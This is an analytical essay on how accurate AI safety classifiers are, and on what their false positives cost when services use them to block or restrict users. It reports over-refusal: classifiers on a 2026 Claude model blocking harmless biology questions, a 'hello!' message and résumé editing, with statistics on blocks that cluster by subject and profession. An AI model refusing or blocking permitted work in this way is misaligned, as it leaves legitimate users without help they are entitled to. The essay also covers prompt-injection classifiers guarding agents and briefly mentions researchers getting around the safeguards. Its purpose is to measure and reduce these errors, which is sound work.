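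Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, often worked well. A classifier computes a raw number, the logit, before converting it into a probability. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant, the temperature, which the developer fits on labelled examples not used in training. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. With a temperature of 3, for example, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82.

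*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers. Several of the models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

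*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six main models were overconfident, with an expected calibration error between 12.6% and 36.8%. Temperature scaling, with temperatures between 2.7 and 9, reduced this error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Four dedicated guard models had fewer false positives and better calibration on average, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful items.

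As Hu points out, temperature scaling changes no decisions in this test, because the threshold is 50% and scaling never moves a score across 50%. At any other threshold, the correction matters a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B, the most overconfident model, needed a temperature of 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.62. For this model, a 75% threshold on corrected scores is equivalent to a threshold of 0.99995 on uncorrected ones. A team that tests its moderator at 50% and then raises the threshold for a more serious penalty could miss the overconfidence.

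The same model's poor calibration would mostly hurt people who write harmless text. Its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. It flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured 13 guard models on seven datasets that they had kept out of their own model's training. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, tests whether a text is easier to reconstruct on the assumption that it is safe or that it is unsafe, and it had the lowest average error. These are five of the 13:

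| Model | Lowest ECE on any dataset | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 1.9% | 16.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2.5% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 2.1% | 23.8% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.2% | 26.9% | 13.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 3.3% | 65.4% | 25.8% |

All five classifiers did best on the same dataset, but their worst results came from three different ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise an error of about 2% for WildGuard, and a customer could see an error more than ten times as high. WildGuard did worst on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, and a wrongful penalty is most likely in these cases.

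Training can improve calibration somewhat. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guard models to be more robust to changes in wording cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on one benchmark. After training, the average ECE across all the models was still about 29%. None of these studies covers the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use for enforcement, so the results show what can go wrong with such scores but don't measure how accurate those companies' scores are.

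*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) emphasizes that even perfectly calibrated scores are guaranteed to be correct only on average. Of 100 accounts scored 0.8, 50 might have a true probability of 98% and 50 a true probability of 62%. The score is correct for the group, but a system with a 75% threshold wrongly penalizes the second 50, whose true probability is below the threshold. If those 50 accounts belong to security professionals, whose normal work resembles an attack, these mistakes all fall on one occupation while the reliability diagram still looks perfect.

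How well the reject option works depends on whether the classifier is less confident when it is wrong, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about and measured the error rate on the rest. It fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B, even though OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors. Temperature scaling can't help here because it doesn't change the order of the scores. *CorrectGuard* (2026) instead uses a second model to estimate whether a guardrail's decision is right. When the guardrail was already strong, the second model improved accuracy only a little, but it was still good at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones. It may therefore be more useful for choosing which cases to refer than for overruling the guardrail.

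### When the population changes

Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration examples come from the same population as the later cases. This assumption often fails in enforcement systems, most simply because the base rate changes. Researchers tend to use test sets in which about half the items are harmful, while on a real service the share may be one in a thousand. LLaDA-Guard, for example, converts its scores into probabilities on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

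If only the base rate changes, an operator can correct the score. The odds of harm are p / (1 − p), and the corrected odds are

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

On a test set that is half harmful, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds that a case is harmful are 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the probability is about 0.9%. To have a 75% probability of being harmful at a base rate of 1%, a case would need a score of about 0.997 on the scale calibrated to the test set. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) says the great practical advantage of calibrated scores is that the user knows how to move the threshold when the base rate or the costs change. It also notes that a system with only one threshold needs accurate calibration only at that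 point. A service with several levels of penalty needs accurate calibration at the threshold for each level.

The base rate can also change which classifier is best. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items in Hu's test, far more than any other main model, but it also flagged the fewest harmless ones. By Hu's formula for weighing errors, it is the best of the six when 5% or less of content is harmful, unless misses count much more than false positives.

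The correction doesn't work if the cases change. Liu and colleagues had guard models classify answers from ten chatbots, and Llama Guard 2's calibration error ranged from 5.8% to 39.4% depending on which chatbot wrote them. A company that replaces its chatbot may therefore worsen its classifier's calibration without changing the classifier. On prompts written to defeat safeguards, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

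Recalibrating requires new labelled cases, which may not exist yet. A partial substitute is contextual calibration, in which the developer gives the classifier meaningless text and measures how strongly it favours "safe" or "unsafe". *UniGuard* (2026) includes the method among its baselines, and Liu and colleagues found it useful for prompts when they had no labelled data. It can correct a general bias, but it can't identify which new kinds of harmless text the classifier is likely to flag.

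*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design for AI agents in which a separate program checks each action before the agent can carry it out. One of the checks is a classifier trained on about 16,000 examples of text to recognise prompt injection, or hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. It correctly classified about 98.8% of the examples held back for testing. In Parallax, the classifier judges actions such as writing a file or sending an email.

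At its strictest setting, Parallax blocked all 280 attacks in the test but also 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these false positives, each with a reported confidence of 1.00. The other four came from a language model that judges actions without access to the user's goal.

Parallax blocks an action if the classifier labels it an injection with a confidence of at least 0.85, and it sends less certain cases to a language model. This reject option did not protect the 14 legitimate actions from being blocked, because the classifier was confident about all of them. Raising the threshold would not have helped either. The actions were unlike the classifier's training text, so its high accuracy on that text did not predict these errors.

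Fokou's solution was to send seven types of action to the language model instead of the classifier. With this default setting, Parallax blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions and let through three of the 280 attacks. This is a much better balance, but 50 actions are too few to show that false positives are rare. If the true rate were almost 6%, 50 independent trials would still produce no errors about 5% of the time. Before reporting the final results, Fokou also added rules to close gaps that testing had revealed, so the attack results probably look somewhat better than they should.

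### Conformal calibration

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that a cost-based threshold can't guarantee any particular error rate if the scores are unreliable. Conformal calibration gives a guarantee using only the order of the scores, without treating them as probabilities.

An operator can limit misses to 5% by scoring n known violations with the classifier and setting the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is 0.05 × (n + 1), rounded down. With 99 violations, k is 5. A new violation from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold, no matter how badly calibrated the classifier is.

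With fewer than 19 violations, k is zero, and the method can meet a 5% target only with a threshold that blocks everything.

In Ray's experiment, 23 judges, a mix of general language models and dedicated guard models, scored the same 132 instructions from a test suite for AI agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were malicious goals. Ray repeatedly split the items in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. Each half contained only 17 or 18 violations, so few that the 5% target forced every judge to block everything. An almost perfect judge would have had the same result.

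At a 10% target, k is 1, so the single violation with the lowest score sets the threshold. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the system missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless items. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the sample was too small to rule out a true miss rate above 20%.

Part of the difficulty was that the judges received only the instructions, and some malicious goals read like normal requests unless the reader knows they came from an attacker. One mild-looking violation is enough to pull the threshold down into the range of harmless tasks. In a separate test, Ray kept the action and wording the same and changed only whether the instruction came from the user or an untrusted source. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version a higher score in 116 of 123 pairs, while a model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in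 the rest. A capable judge can therefore take the source of an instruction into account if the system supplies it.

A better judge also blocks fewer harmless actions under the same guarantee. On another set of 60 actions, with a 10% target, the average share of harmless actions blocked was 3% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 58% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 100% for a model with half a billion parameters. Ray used small samples here too, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences between the judges were very large.

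The guarantee covers only misses, so a system that blocks everyone meets it. It is also an average over possible samples and future cases, so the miss rate may exceed 5% for some types of violation or for the threshold that a particular sample produced. The guarantee depends on future violations resembling the collected ones, which stops being true when attackers manipulate their scores or the service gains a new kind of user. For a task with many steps, Ray's basic method divides the permitted risk among them. Keeping the risk of any miss below 10% over 20 steps requires a target of 0.5% per step, and therefore at least 199 known violations.

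For a penalty that is hard to undo, it makes more sense to apply the method to harmless cases and limit false positives. An operator who wants a false-positive rate of at most 0.05% needs at least 1,999 known harmless cases and a threshold above the highest score among them. This is feasible for most services because harmless cases are much easier to collect than violations. However, the classifier in the million-session example already had a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and only about 15% of its flags were correct. Under the assumptions above, closing those accounts would require 75% to be correct, so the operator would still need an estimate of the base rate or a separate check before imposing the penalty.

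## How small error rates add up under repeated screening

A false-positive rate of 0.05% is negligible for a single message, but AI services check every message. Someone who sends a chatbot eight harmless messages each working day sends about 2,000 a year, so they can expect about one false flag a year. If the flag only blocks one answer, they will soon forget it. If it can lead to a restriction, the harm depends on how many flags the rule requires and how long the restriction lasts.

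### The repeated-screening formula

Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags each harmless exchange with probability a, and that its errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. A harmless user gets through one exchange without a flag with probability 1 − a, and through n exchanges with probability (1 − a)^n. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

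1 − (1 − a)^n

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and its errors are independent, a user with 2,000 harmless exchanges has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. The chance is below 100%, even though such users average one false flag each, because some get several and others get none.

Some services wait for several flags before they restrict anyone. If m = a × n is the average number of false flags per user, the chance of three or more is approximately

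1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

After 2,000 exchanges, m is 1 and the chance is about 8%.

| Harmless exchanges | At least one false flag | At least three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.002% |
| 500 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 88% |

A three-flag rule protects light users very well, but if old flags never expire, it only delays the restriction for everyone else. Among harmless users who each have 2,000 exchanges a year, 88% would reach three flags within five years.

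The same formula applies to the system Claude uses to rate its own conversations, which has a false-positive rate of 1% according to Zhang and colleagues. If the errors were independent, someone with 300 harmless conversations a year would have a 95% chance of being flagged at least once. A service that used these flags to suspend accounts, rather than only to choose what a human reviews first, would suspend almost all its regular users within a year.

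If a single flag triggers a permanent restriction, the share of harmless users who are restricted can only grow. In the example, it would be 63% after one year, 86% after two and 95% after three.

### When the errors fall on the same people

A classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it usually gives similar scores to similar texts. A person who keeps writing about the same subject therefore tends to get the same error again. In an extreme case, the average error rate is still 0.05%, but 1% of users face a rate of 5% and everyone else faces none.

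The table compares the two cases for 10,000 harmless users, each with 2,000 exchanges a year in 100 sessions of 20.

| | Errors fall evenly | Errors fall on 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| False flags in total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exchanges with a false flag | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Sessions with a false flag | 1.0% | 0.64% |
| Users with at least one false flag | about 6,300 | 100 |
| Users with at least three | about 800 | 100 |
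| False flags per affected user | 1.6 | 100 |

Clustering spares most people from false flags. For any average error rate, the share of users with at least one false flag is highest when errors fall evenly, so the formula gives an upper limit on that share if an operator knows only the average. But the 100 affected users are almost certain to be locked out, even under the three-flag rule, because they reach their third flag after 60 exchanges on average, or less than two weeks at eight per working day.

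A short trial can therefore mislead an operator who assumes independence. After 100 exchanges per user, the formula gives an expected number of 0.2 users with three false flags, out of 10,000. In the clustered case, the expected number is about 88.

The rule fails because it treats each flag as new evidence. A harmless user would rarely get three independent flags, so three of them would be evidence against the user. If the same harmless word causes all three, the second and third add almost no evidence to the first.

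### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A day later, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026, The Register) covered a bug report by Mike Famulare, who studies disease at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare used Fable in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and wrote that the classifier moved the first message to Opus 4.8 in "essentially every session on my account". In one session, Famulare had typed only "hello!".

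Both statements can be true, because an average of 5% could mean that every user meets the fallback in one session out of 20 or that one user in 20 meets it in every session. Claburn considered it unclear whether the false-positive rate was above or below 5%. But if Anthropic's figure is right, false flags can't affect more than 5% of all sessions, because the figure includes every trigger, correct or not. An individual user could still be falsely flagged in more than 5% of their own sessions.

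According to *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by Hyrax, which sells code-review software, Famulare documented six affected sessions in a row. If each session independently had a 5% chance of being affected, the chance of six in a row would be one in 64 million. Claburn puts the number of users at 18 to 30 million, so this could conceivably happen to someone by luck, but it would be an odd coincidence if that person was a disease researcher. Famulare thought the classifier was reacting to text that Claude Code sends with every request, including the names of connected data sources, one of which contained the words "Global Burden of Disease". If this is correct, rewording the requests could not have prevented the flags, and starting a new session would have sent the same names again.

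The subject of a request made a large difference. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester asked Fable 120 harmless exam questions, also through Claude Code. The questions were the first 15 in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used test for language models.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
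| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The overall block rate of 36% is a poor guide to what any one student would see, because every biology question was blocked, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while no philosophy question was. With only 15 questions per subject, a subject with no blocks could still have a true block rate of up to about 18%, but chance can't explain the gap between biology and mathematics. The mathematics result also suggests that the standard text Claude Code sends with each request was not enough to trigger a flag, which fits Famulare's suspicion about the names of the data sources.

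Other testers found similar differences. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable fell back on roughly 8% of tasks in a general index, mostly science questions, and refused about 35% of tasks in a test of long projects. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, whereas the anonymous tester saw no blocks in computer security. The tester suggests this is because the cybersecurity classifier responds more to code and practical operations than to concepts.

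### Why errors cluster

Much of the clustering was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wider margin raises the error rate for people whose requests lie close to the forbidden subjects, but not for someone who asks for recipes.

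Anthropic says the alternative to broad blocking in biology was to launch later for everyone. Biologists therefore missed an upgrade but lost little they already had. This argument would not justify suspending their accounts, because that would leave them worse off than before the launch.

Profession has much the same effect as subject, because people work on the same subjects every day. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, people who use Fable for routine cybersecurity tasks should expect "high fallback rates". Even paperwork can trigger a flag. Claburn lists a bug report about Fable refusing to help edit an application security architect's résumé.

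The effects of a safeguard can be concentrated in a few organisations. Fable's system card, the safety document published with the model, estimated that the model's original safeguard against the development of competing AI models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, as Claburn reported. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would affect at least 3%. These figures include requests that Anthropic meant to catch, so they are not error rates.

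The evidence on language is much thinner. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* mentions complaints that an earlier Claude model refused prompts in Russian, structural biology work and material for teaching cybersecurity, but it doesn't count the Russian prompts the model answered normally. A classifier trained mainly on English text could plausibly flag harmless prompts in other languages more often, because it has fewer examples of them to learn from, but the complaints don't show how large this effect is.

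Stored context can turn one error into many, because the classifiers screen the flagged text again with each new request. Bricken and colleagues note that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests. A program that automatically retries twice could therefore collect three flags within seconds from a single harmless paragraph. Several AI agents reading the same file could also trigger repeated flags. A service that treated each flag as a separate strike would count the same mistake several times.

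Errors can also cluster in time. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on the day after launch but soon afterwards got a normal answer. A later update can also increase errors. Before Fable returned on 1 July after a suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get around the safeguards, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless coding and debugging. An update like this raises the error rate for many programmers at once, so under a strike rule, thousands of them could reach the limit in the same week without changing how they work.

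### Expiry dates, rolling windows and extensions

If restrictions expire, the share of harmless users under restriction eventually settles at a stable level, where as many people enter the state each day as leave it. Let λ be the number of wrongful restrictions per year for each unrestricted harmless user, and D the average duration in years. The share under restriction is then

λD / (1 + λD)

When this share is small, it is roughly λ × D, the rate of wrongful entry times the average duration. Similarly, a hospital that admits ten patients a day for an average stay of five days fills 50 beds.

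Suppose a service has a million harmless users, each of whom gets one false flag a year on average, and each flag restricts the account for seven days. The approximation gives 1 × 7/365, or 1.9%, so about 19,000 of them are under restriction at any moment. The number would be about 110 with a one-hour restriction and about 76,000 with a 30-day restriction, slightly below the 82,000 that the approximation gives for 30 days.

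Halving a restriction's duration therefore helps harmless users about as much as halving the rate of wrongful restrictions. It is also much easier, because the operator only has to change a setting, whereas a better classifier may take months to train. However, shorter restrictions also let attackers return sooner.

The average duration is the relevant figure, and a few very long restrictions can account for most of it. If nine restrictions last a day and the tenth lasts a year, the average is about 37 days. The long one makes up nearly 98% of the total time, even though an operator could truthfully say that most restrictions end within a day.

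Letting restrictions expire helps much less when the errors cluster on certain users. The next table shows the share of time that two harmless users spend under restriction. Both have 2,000 exchanges a year, but one faces an error rate of 0.05% and the other 5%. The flags come at random times, and the users keep working at the same pace.

| Rule | One false flag a year | 100 false flags a year |
|---|---|---|
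| One flag restricts the account for seven days | 1.9% | 66% |
| One flag restricts it for seven days, and each new flag restarts the period | 1.9% | 85% |
| Three flags within 30 days restrict it for seven days, after which the count returns to zero | 0.006% | 39% |

Some systems, such as OpenAI's account-level checks of mid-2026, extend a restriction if the user gets another flag before it ends. This makes almost no difference to the user with one false flag a year, who is unlikely to get another within the same week. For the user with 100, the average restriction lasts 21 days instead of seven, because it ends only after a full week without a flag.

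The rule in the last row counts only flags from the most recent 30 days (a rolling window). This works very well against scattered errors. Only about 0.3% of users with one false flag a year would be restricted in a given year, compared with 8% in the first year if flags never expired. But the user with 100 false flags a year gets three in 11 days on average, so the window hardly helps them.

If old flags still count after a restriction, a single new one is usually enough to restrict this user again, and their share of time under restriction rises from 39% to nearly two-thirds. Any service that counts strikes, as Meta does, has to decide whether old strikes still count after a penalty.

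Famulare's case is an extreme version of this problem. Each fallback lasted only one conversation, which is short for an automated penalty. But if the first message of nearly every new session triggers another fallback, the user still spends almost all their time on the weaker model.

### Which figures a service should report

A service should report its rate of false flags per request, per session and per user-year, because no single rate covers all three. If errors fall evenly, the classifier in the earlier example has a rate of 0.05% per request, 1% per session and 63% per user-year. Only the last figure gives a regular user's chance of being wrongly flagged at least once during the year.

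The per-request rate is useful for comparing classifiers, and the per-session rate shows how often an error interrupts someone's work. For a year of use, the service should report the share of harmless users with at least one false flag, the share with three or more, the share it restricted, and how long the worst-affected 1% spent under restriction. Without the last figure, errors concentrated on a few users look better than errors spread evenly, because only 1% of users have a false flag instead of 63%. Separate rates by subject and language would show who the 1% are.

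A percentage improvement isn't enough to work out an error rate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, says that the company's new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from them. Interventions include correct blocks, and some of the improvement comes from a policy change, since Anthropic now lets Fable search for software vulnerabilities. A 60% fall could be from 5% of sessions to 2%, or from 0.5% to 0.2%.

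The same problem affects the biology safeguards. In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. In September, it gave the same percentage for a narrower group, harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests in virology and molecular design still went to a weaker model after the update, so a virologist might have noticed no improvement.

A service also has to say what it counts as a false positive. In June, Anthropic used the term for harmless requests that fell within its deliberate safety margin, but in a September document on Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, deliberately blocking a harmless question does not count as an error. Widening the margin could then lock out more harmless people without raising the reported false-positive rate.

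Someone has to read a sample of the flags to find out how many were wrong, and has to do so before the service deletes the data. For Fable 5, Anthropic announced at launch that it would keep traffic for 30 days and then delete it in almost all cases. A service with such a rule could review a sample every month and keep only the results and the number of flags per user. It could then estimate the yearly figures without storing a year of conversations.

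## Why enforcement hides its own errors

When a service blocks a request, a reviewer can still read it and judge whether it broke a rule, but cannot observe what the user would have done with an answer. Refused payments and closed accounts present the same problem. A service therefore has its weakest evidence about the cases it penalizes, which include all its false positives.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

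*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and illustrated it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. If the judge detains someone who would have returned, the court's records don't show the mistake. The "labels" are the known outcomes that researchers use to train or test a classifier, and they are selective because earlier decisions determined which ones exist. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. Estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients go on to the definitive examination (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

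D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a machine-learning system would decide better than its loan officers. D'Amour could check the system's decision when it rejected a loan that an officer had approved, because the borrower had either repaid or defaulted, but not when it approved a loan that an officer had refused, because no loan had been made. A default costs the lender money and appears in its accounts, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant and the lender never observes it.

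This biases an enforcement system's evidence towards strictness. An operator can show that a stricter classifier would have stopped sessions that later turned out to be harmful, but it has no outcomes to show that a more lenient one would have been safe. If a new classifier would let through 300 of the 590 sessions flagged in the earlier example of a million, then for all the operator knows, anywhere from none to 300 of them were harmful. D'Amour shows that the width of this range depends on the share of cases that the current system penalizes and the new one would not, so the operator can learn less from old outcomes about a classifier that would remove more false positives.

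Courts can partly check their own errors because judges differ. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict colleague would detain, and what those defendants do next is evidence about the strict judge's decisions. A fixed threshold removes this variation, since every case above it gets the penalty. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of entering the labelled data, which is rarely a reasonable assumption in this setting. Automated systems have one advantage over judges, which is that the operator knows exactly what information the classifier used. A judge may react to something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can then give only a range of possible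 answers.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues) describes how selective labels arise in a system that screens card payments. Fixed rules first deny payments that look clearly fraudulent, and only the rest enter the database for later analysis. A classifier then scores the authorised payments and alerts investigators to the riskiest ones. Investigators phone the cardholders and label the payments genuine or fraudulent, but they have time for only a few alerts a day. If nobody disputes one of the remaining payments within a set period, such as a month, the system counts it as genuine. Denied payments therefore never get a label, and frauds that cardholders overlook are labelled genuine.

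Labels from customers also arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real system, only 1% of the cards hit by fraud were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment and 30% within a day. The most recent labels therefore come from the classifier's own alerts.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested a classifier trained only on those alerts. Their data covered more than 75 million payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and they assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day. The classifier picked out the riskiest payments better than one trained on older but complete data. But it was by far the worst of those tested at ranking payments in general, because its training data included so few ordinary ones.

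The researchers then tried a standard correction, importance weighting, which gives more weight to training cases that were unlikely to enter the sample, but it made the alerts less precise. Investigators were more likely to check payments that looked riskier, so the correction gave the least weight to the cases most likely to be fraud. The same method worked when the researchers chose the training payments at random from those above €500, so that selection depended on the amount rather than on how suspicious a payment looked.

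This system was still comparatively well informed, because a person phoned the cardholders it flagged. Hard enforcement has no such step.

### Training on one's own penalties

An operator without independent labels may be tempted to use the penalty as the label, recording each blocked case as a confirmed violation and every other case as harmless. The table shows how this affects the example of a million sessions.

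| | In reality | According to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 100 | 590 |
| Precision of the current classifier | 15% | 100% |
| Share of harmful sessions it catches | 90% | 100% |
| Precision of a perfect classifier | 100% | 90% |
| Share of harmful sessions a perfect classifier catches | 100% | 15% |

A perfect classifier would flag the 100 harmful sessions and nothing else. Judged against this log, it would seem to miss 500 violations and to flag 10 harmless sessions, which are actually the 10 harmful ones that the current classifier missed. An operator who compared the two classifiers on these figures would keep the current one, even though it is worse.

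If the operator trains the next classifier on the log, the new model learns to repeat the old one's decisions, including the 500 mistakes. A harmless phrase that is common in those 500 sessions becomes evidence of harm. The new model may then flag other sessions with the same phrase that the old one let through, and the operator stores these as violations too. The errors don't have to multiply, since a model that copied its predecessor exactly would only repeat the same mistakes, but nothing in the loop reduces them. Checking calibration against the same log doesn't help either, because a score of 0.99 can match the stored labels perfectly while most of the sessions behind it were harmless.

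The obvious alternative, leaving blocked cases out of the training data, can also go badly wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example in which every loan applicant would repay. One applicant in ten has a certain trait, coded as +1, and the other nine are coded as −1. The lender's model multiplies this code by a weight between zero and some maximum, and the lender grants a loan if the result is at least zero. If the weight is above zero, only applicants with the trait get loans. They all repay, so retraining on them pushes the weight up to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, the model then gives people with the trait a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else a 0.7% chance.

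If the lender could have retrained on all applicants, the weight would have fallen to zero and everyone would have got a loan. Instead it refuses nine out of ten good applicants, and its records look excellent because no borrower has ever defaulted. The example is deliberately extreme, since this simple model cannot represent the fact that everybody repays. It shows how large the error can get, even when applicants don't change their behaviour, but not how large it usually is.

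Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the refused cases in the training data, giving each a range of possible probabilities instead of a label, and training the model against the worst case within that range. In their lending experiments, this performed nearly as well as training with every label known. But the result depends on the range. An operator who knows nothing about its blocked cases must use the full range from 0% to 100%, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

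Lenders have long tried to infer the missing labels from accepted applicants, a practice called reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik which found that the necessary assumption holds only under narrow conditions. A more encouraging result comes from *SR-Fraud* (2026), a payment-fraud system that uses stand-in labels to decide which kinds of blocked payments to release. With the stand-ins, the system caught 12.3 percentage points more fraud than a fixed model, compared with 15.0 points with the true labels. But the paper cautions that the stand-ins don't identify the true label of any individual blocked payment. An operator may be able to use them to adjust a rule, but not to tell a particular customer whether the block was a mistake.

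True labels can also mislead if they come only from the most suspicious cases. Insurers typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never look at the rest. In simulations by Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, this practice could keep the model from ever learning the true pattern. Choosing claims at random, but giving those more likely to be fraudulent a higher chance of selection, appeared to fix the problem. Revelas, Boldea and Werker conjecture when this works but don't prove it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out a practical obstacle. Investigators have limited time, so every check on a probably genuine payment replaces a check on a suspicious one.

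### Four ways to estimate false positives

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no estimate based only on records up to today can establish whether today's automatic blocks are correct. The records could be exactly the same whether all of those blocks are correct or all are wrong. Past checks are evidence about current penalties only if the operator assumes that error rates change slowly. Under that assumption, operators have four main sources of evidence.

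| Method | What it measures | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals | Mistakes that users contested and reviewers accepted | Leaves out people who don't appeal |
| Expert relabelling of a random sample | Whether flagged cases break the rule, in a reviewer's opinion | Reviewers may share the classifier's mistakes |
| Running the classifier without enforcement | What flagged users do when nobody stops them | Leaves out reactions to a block |
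| Letting a random share of flagged cases through | What follows a flag when the penalty is absent | Small if the choice is truly random, but some of the cases are harmful |

Successful appeals are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose that 50 of the 500 wrongly flagged people in the example appeal and 40 of them win. An operator who assumes that every other flag was correct would report a precision of 93%, when the true figure is 15%. The overturn rate, which is the share of decided appeals that succeed, is also unreliable because it depends on who appeals. With the same classifier, the rate is 77% if two of the 90 people behind the harmful sessions also appeal and lose, and 36% if 60 of them do.

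**Expert relabelling** avoids this problem because the operator chooses the sample. Reviewers make mistakes too, but a moderate error rate matters less than might be expected. Reviewers who judge 90% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless cases correctly would estimate the precision in the example at 22%, which is too high but leads to the same conclusion.

Mistakes that the reviewer shares with the classifier are more serious. A reviewer who knows that the classifier flagged a message may read it with more suspicion, so it makes sense to mix in unflagged messages and hide which are which. Often the text doesn't show whether the flag was correct, as with OpenAI's example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code. The problem is starker in medicine, where doctors may withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect the patient not to recover, and then nobody can see whether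 the patient would have. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgments of what would have happened to these patients. Such judgments are probably better than no label, but nobody can check them against actual outcomes.

In **shadow mode**, a service records the classifier's flags without applying the penalty. This works best before a new penalty goes live. For example, a service could continue to refuse flagged requests but only record which accounts it would have suspended, then see what those users do over the following month. If an older system is still blocking some cases, the service can't observe what would have happened in them. An AI service also seldom learns what someone did with an answer, so reviewers may have to label the results of a shadow trial as well. The trial also can't show how people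 would have reacted to the penalty.

**Letting a random share of flagged sessions through** comes closest to measuring precision directly. If the service releases 2% of flagged sessions, it gets about 12 releases per million sessions, and about two of those are harmful. Collecting 100 releases would take about 8.5 million sessions. If the true precision is 15%, an estimate from 100 releases would usually be within about seven percentage points of it, which is accurate enough to show that the service shouldn't be closing accounts.

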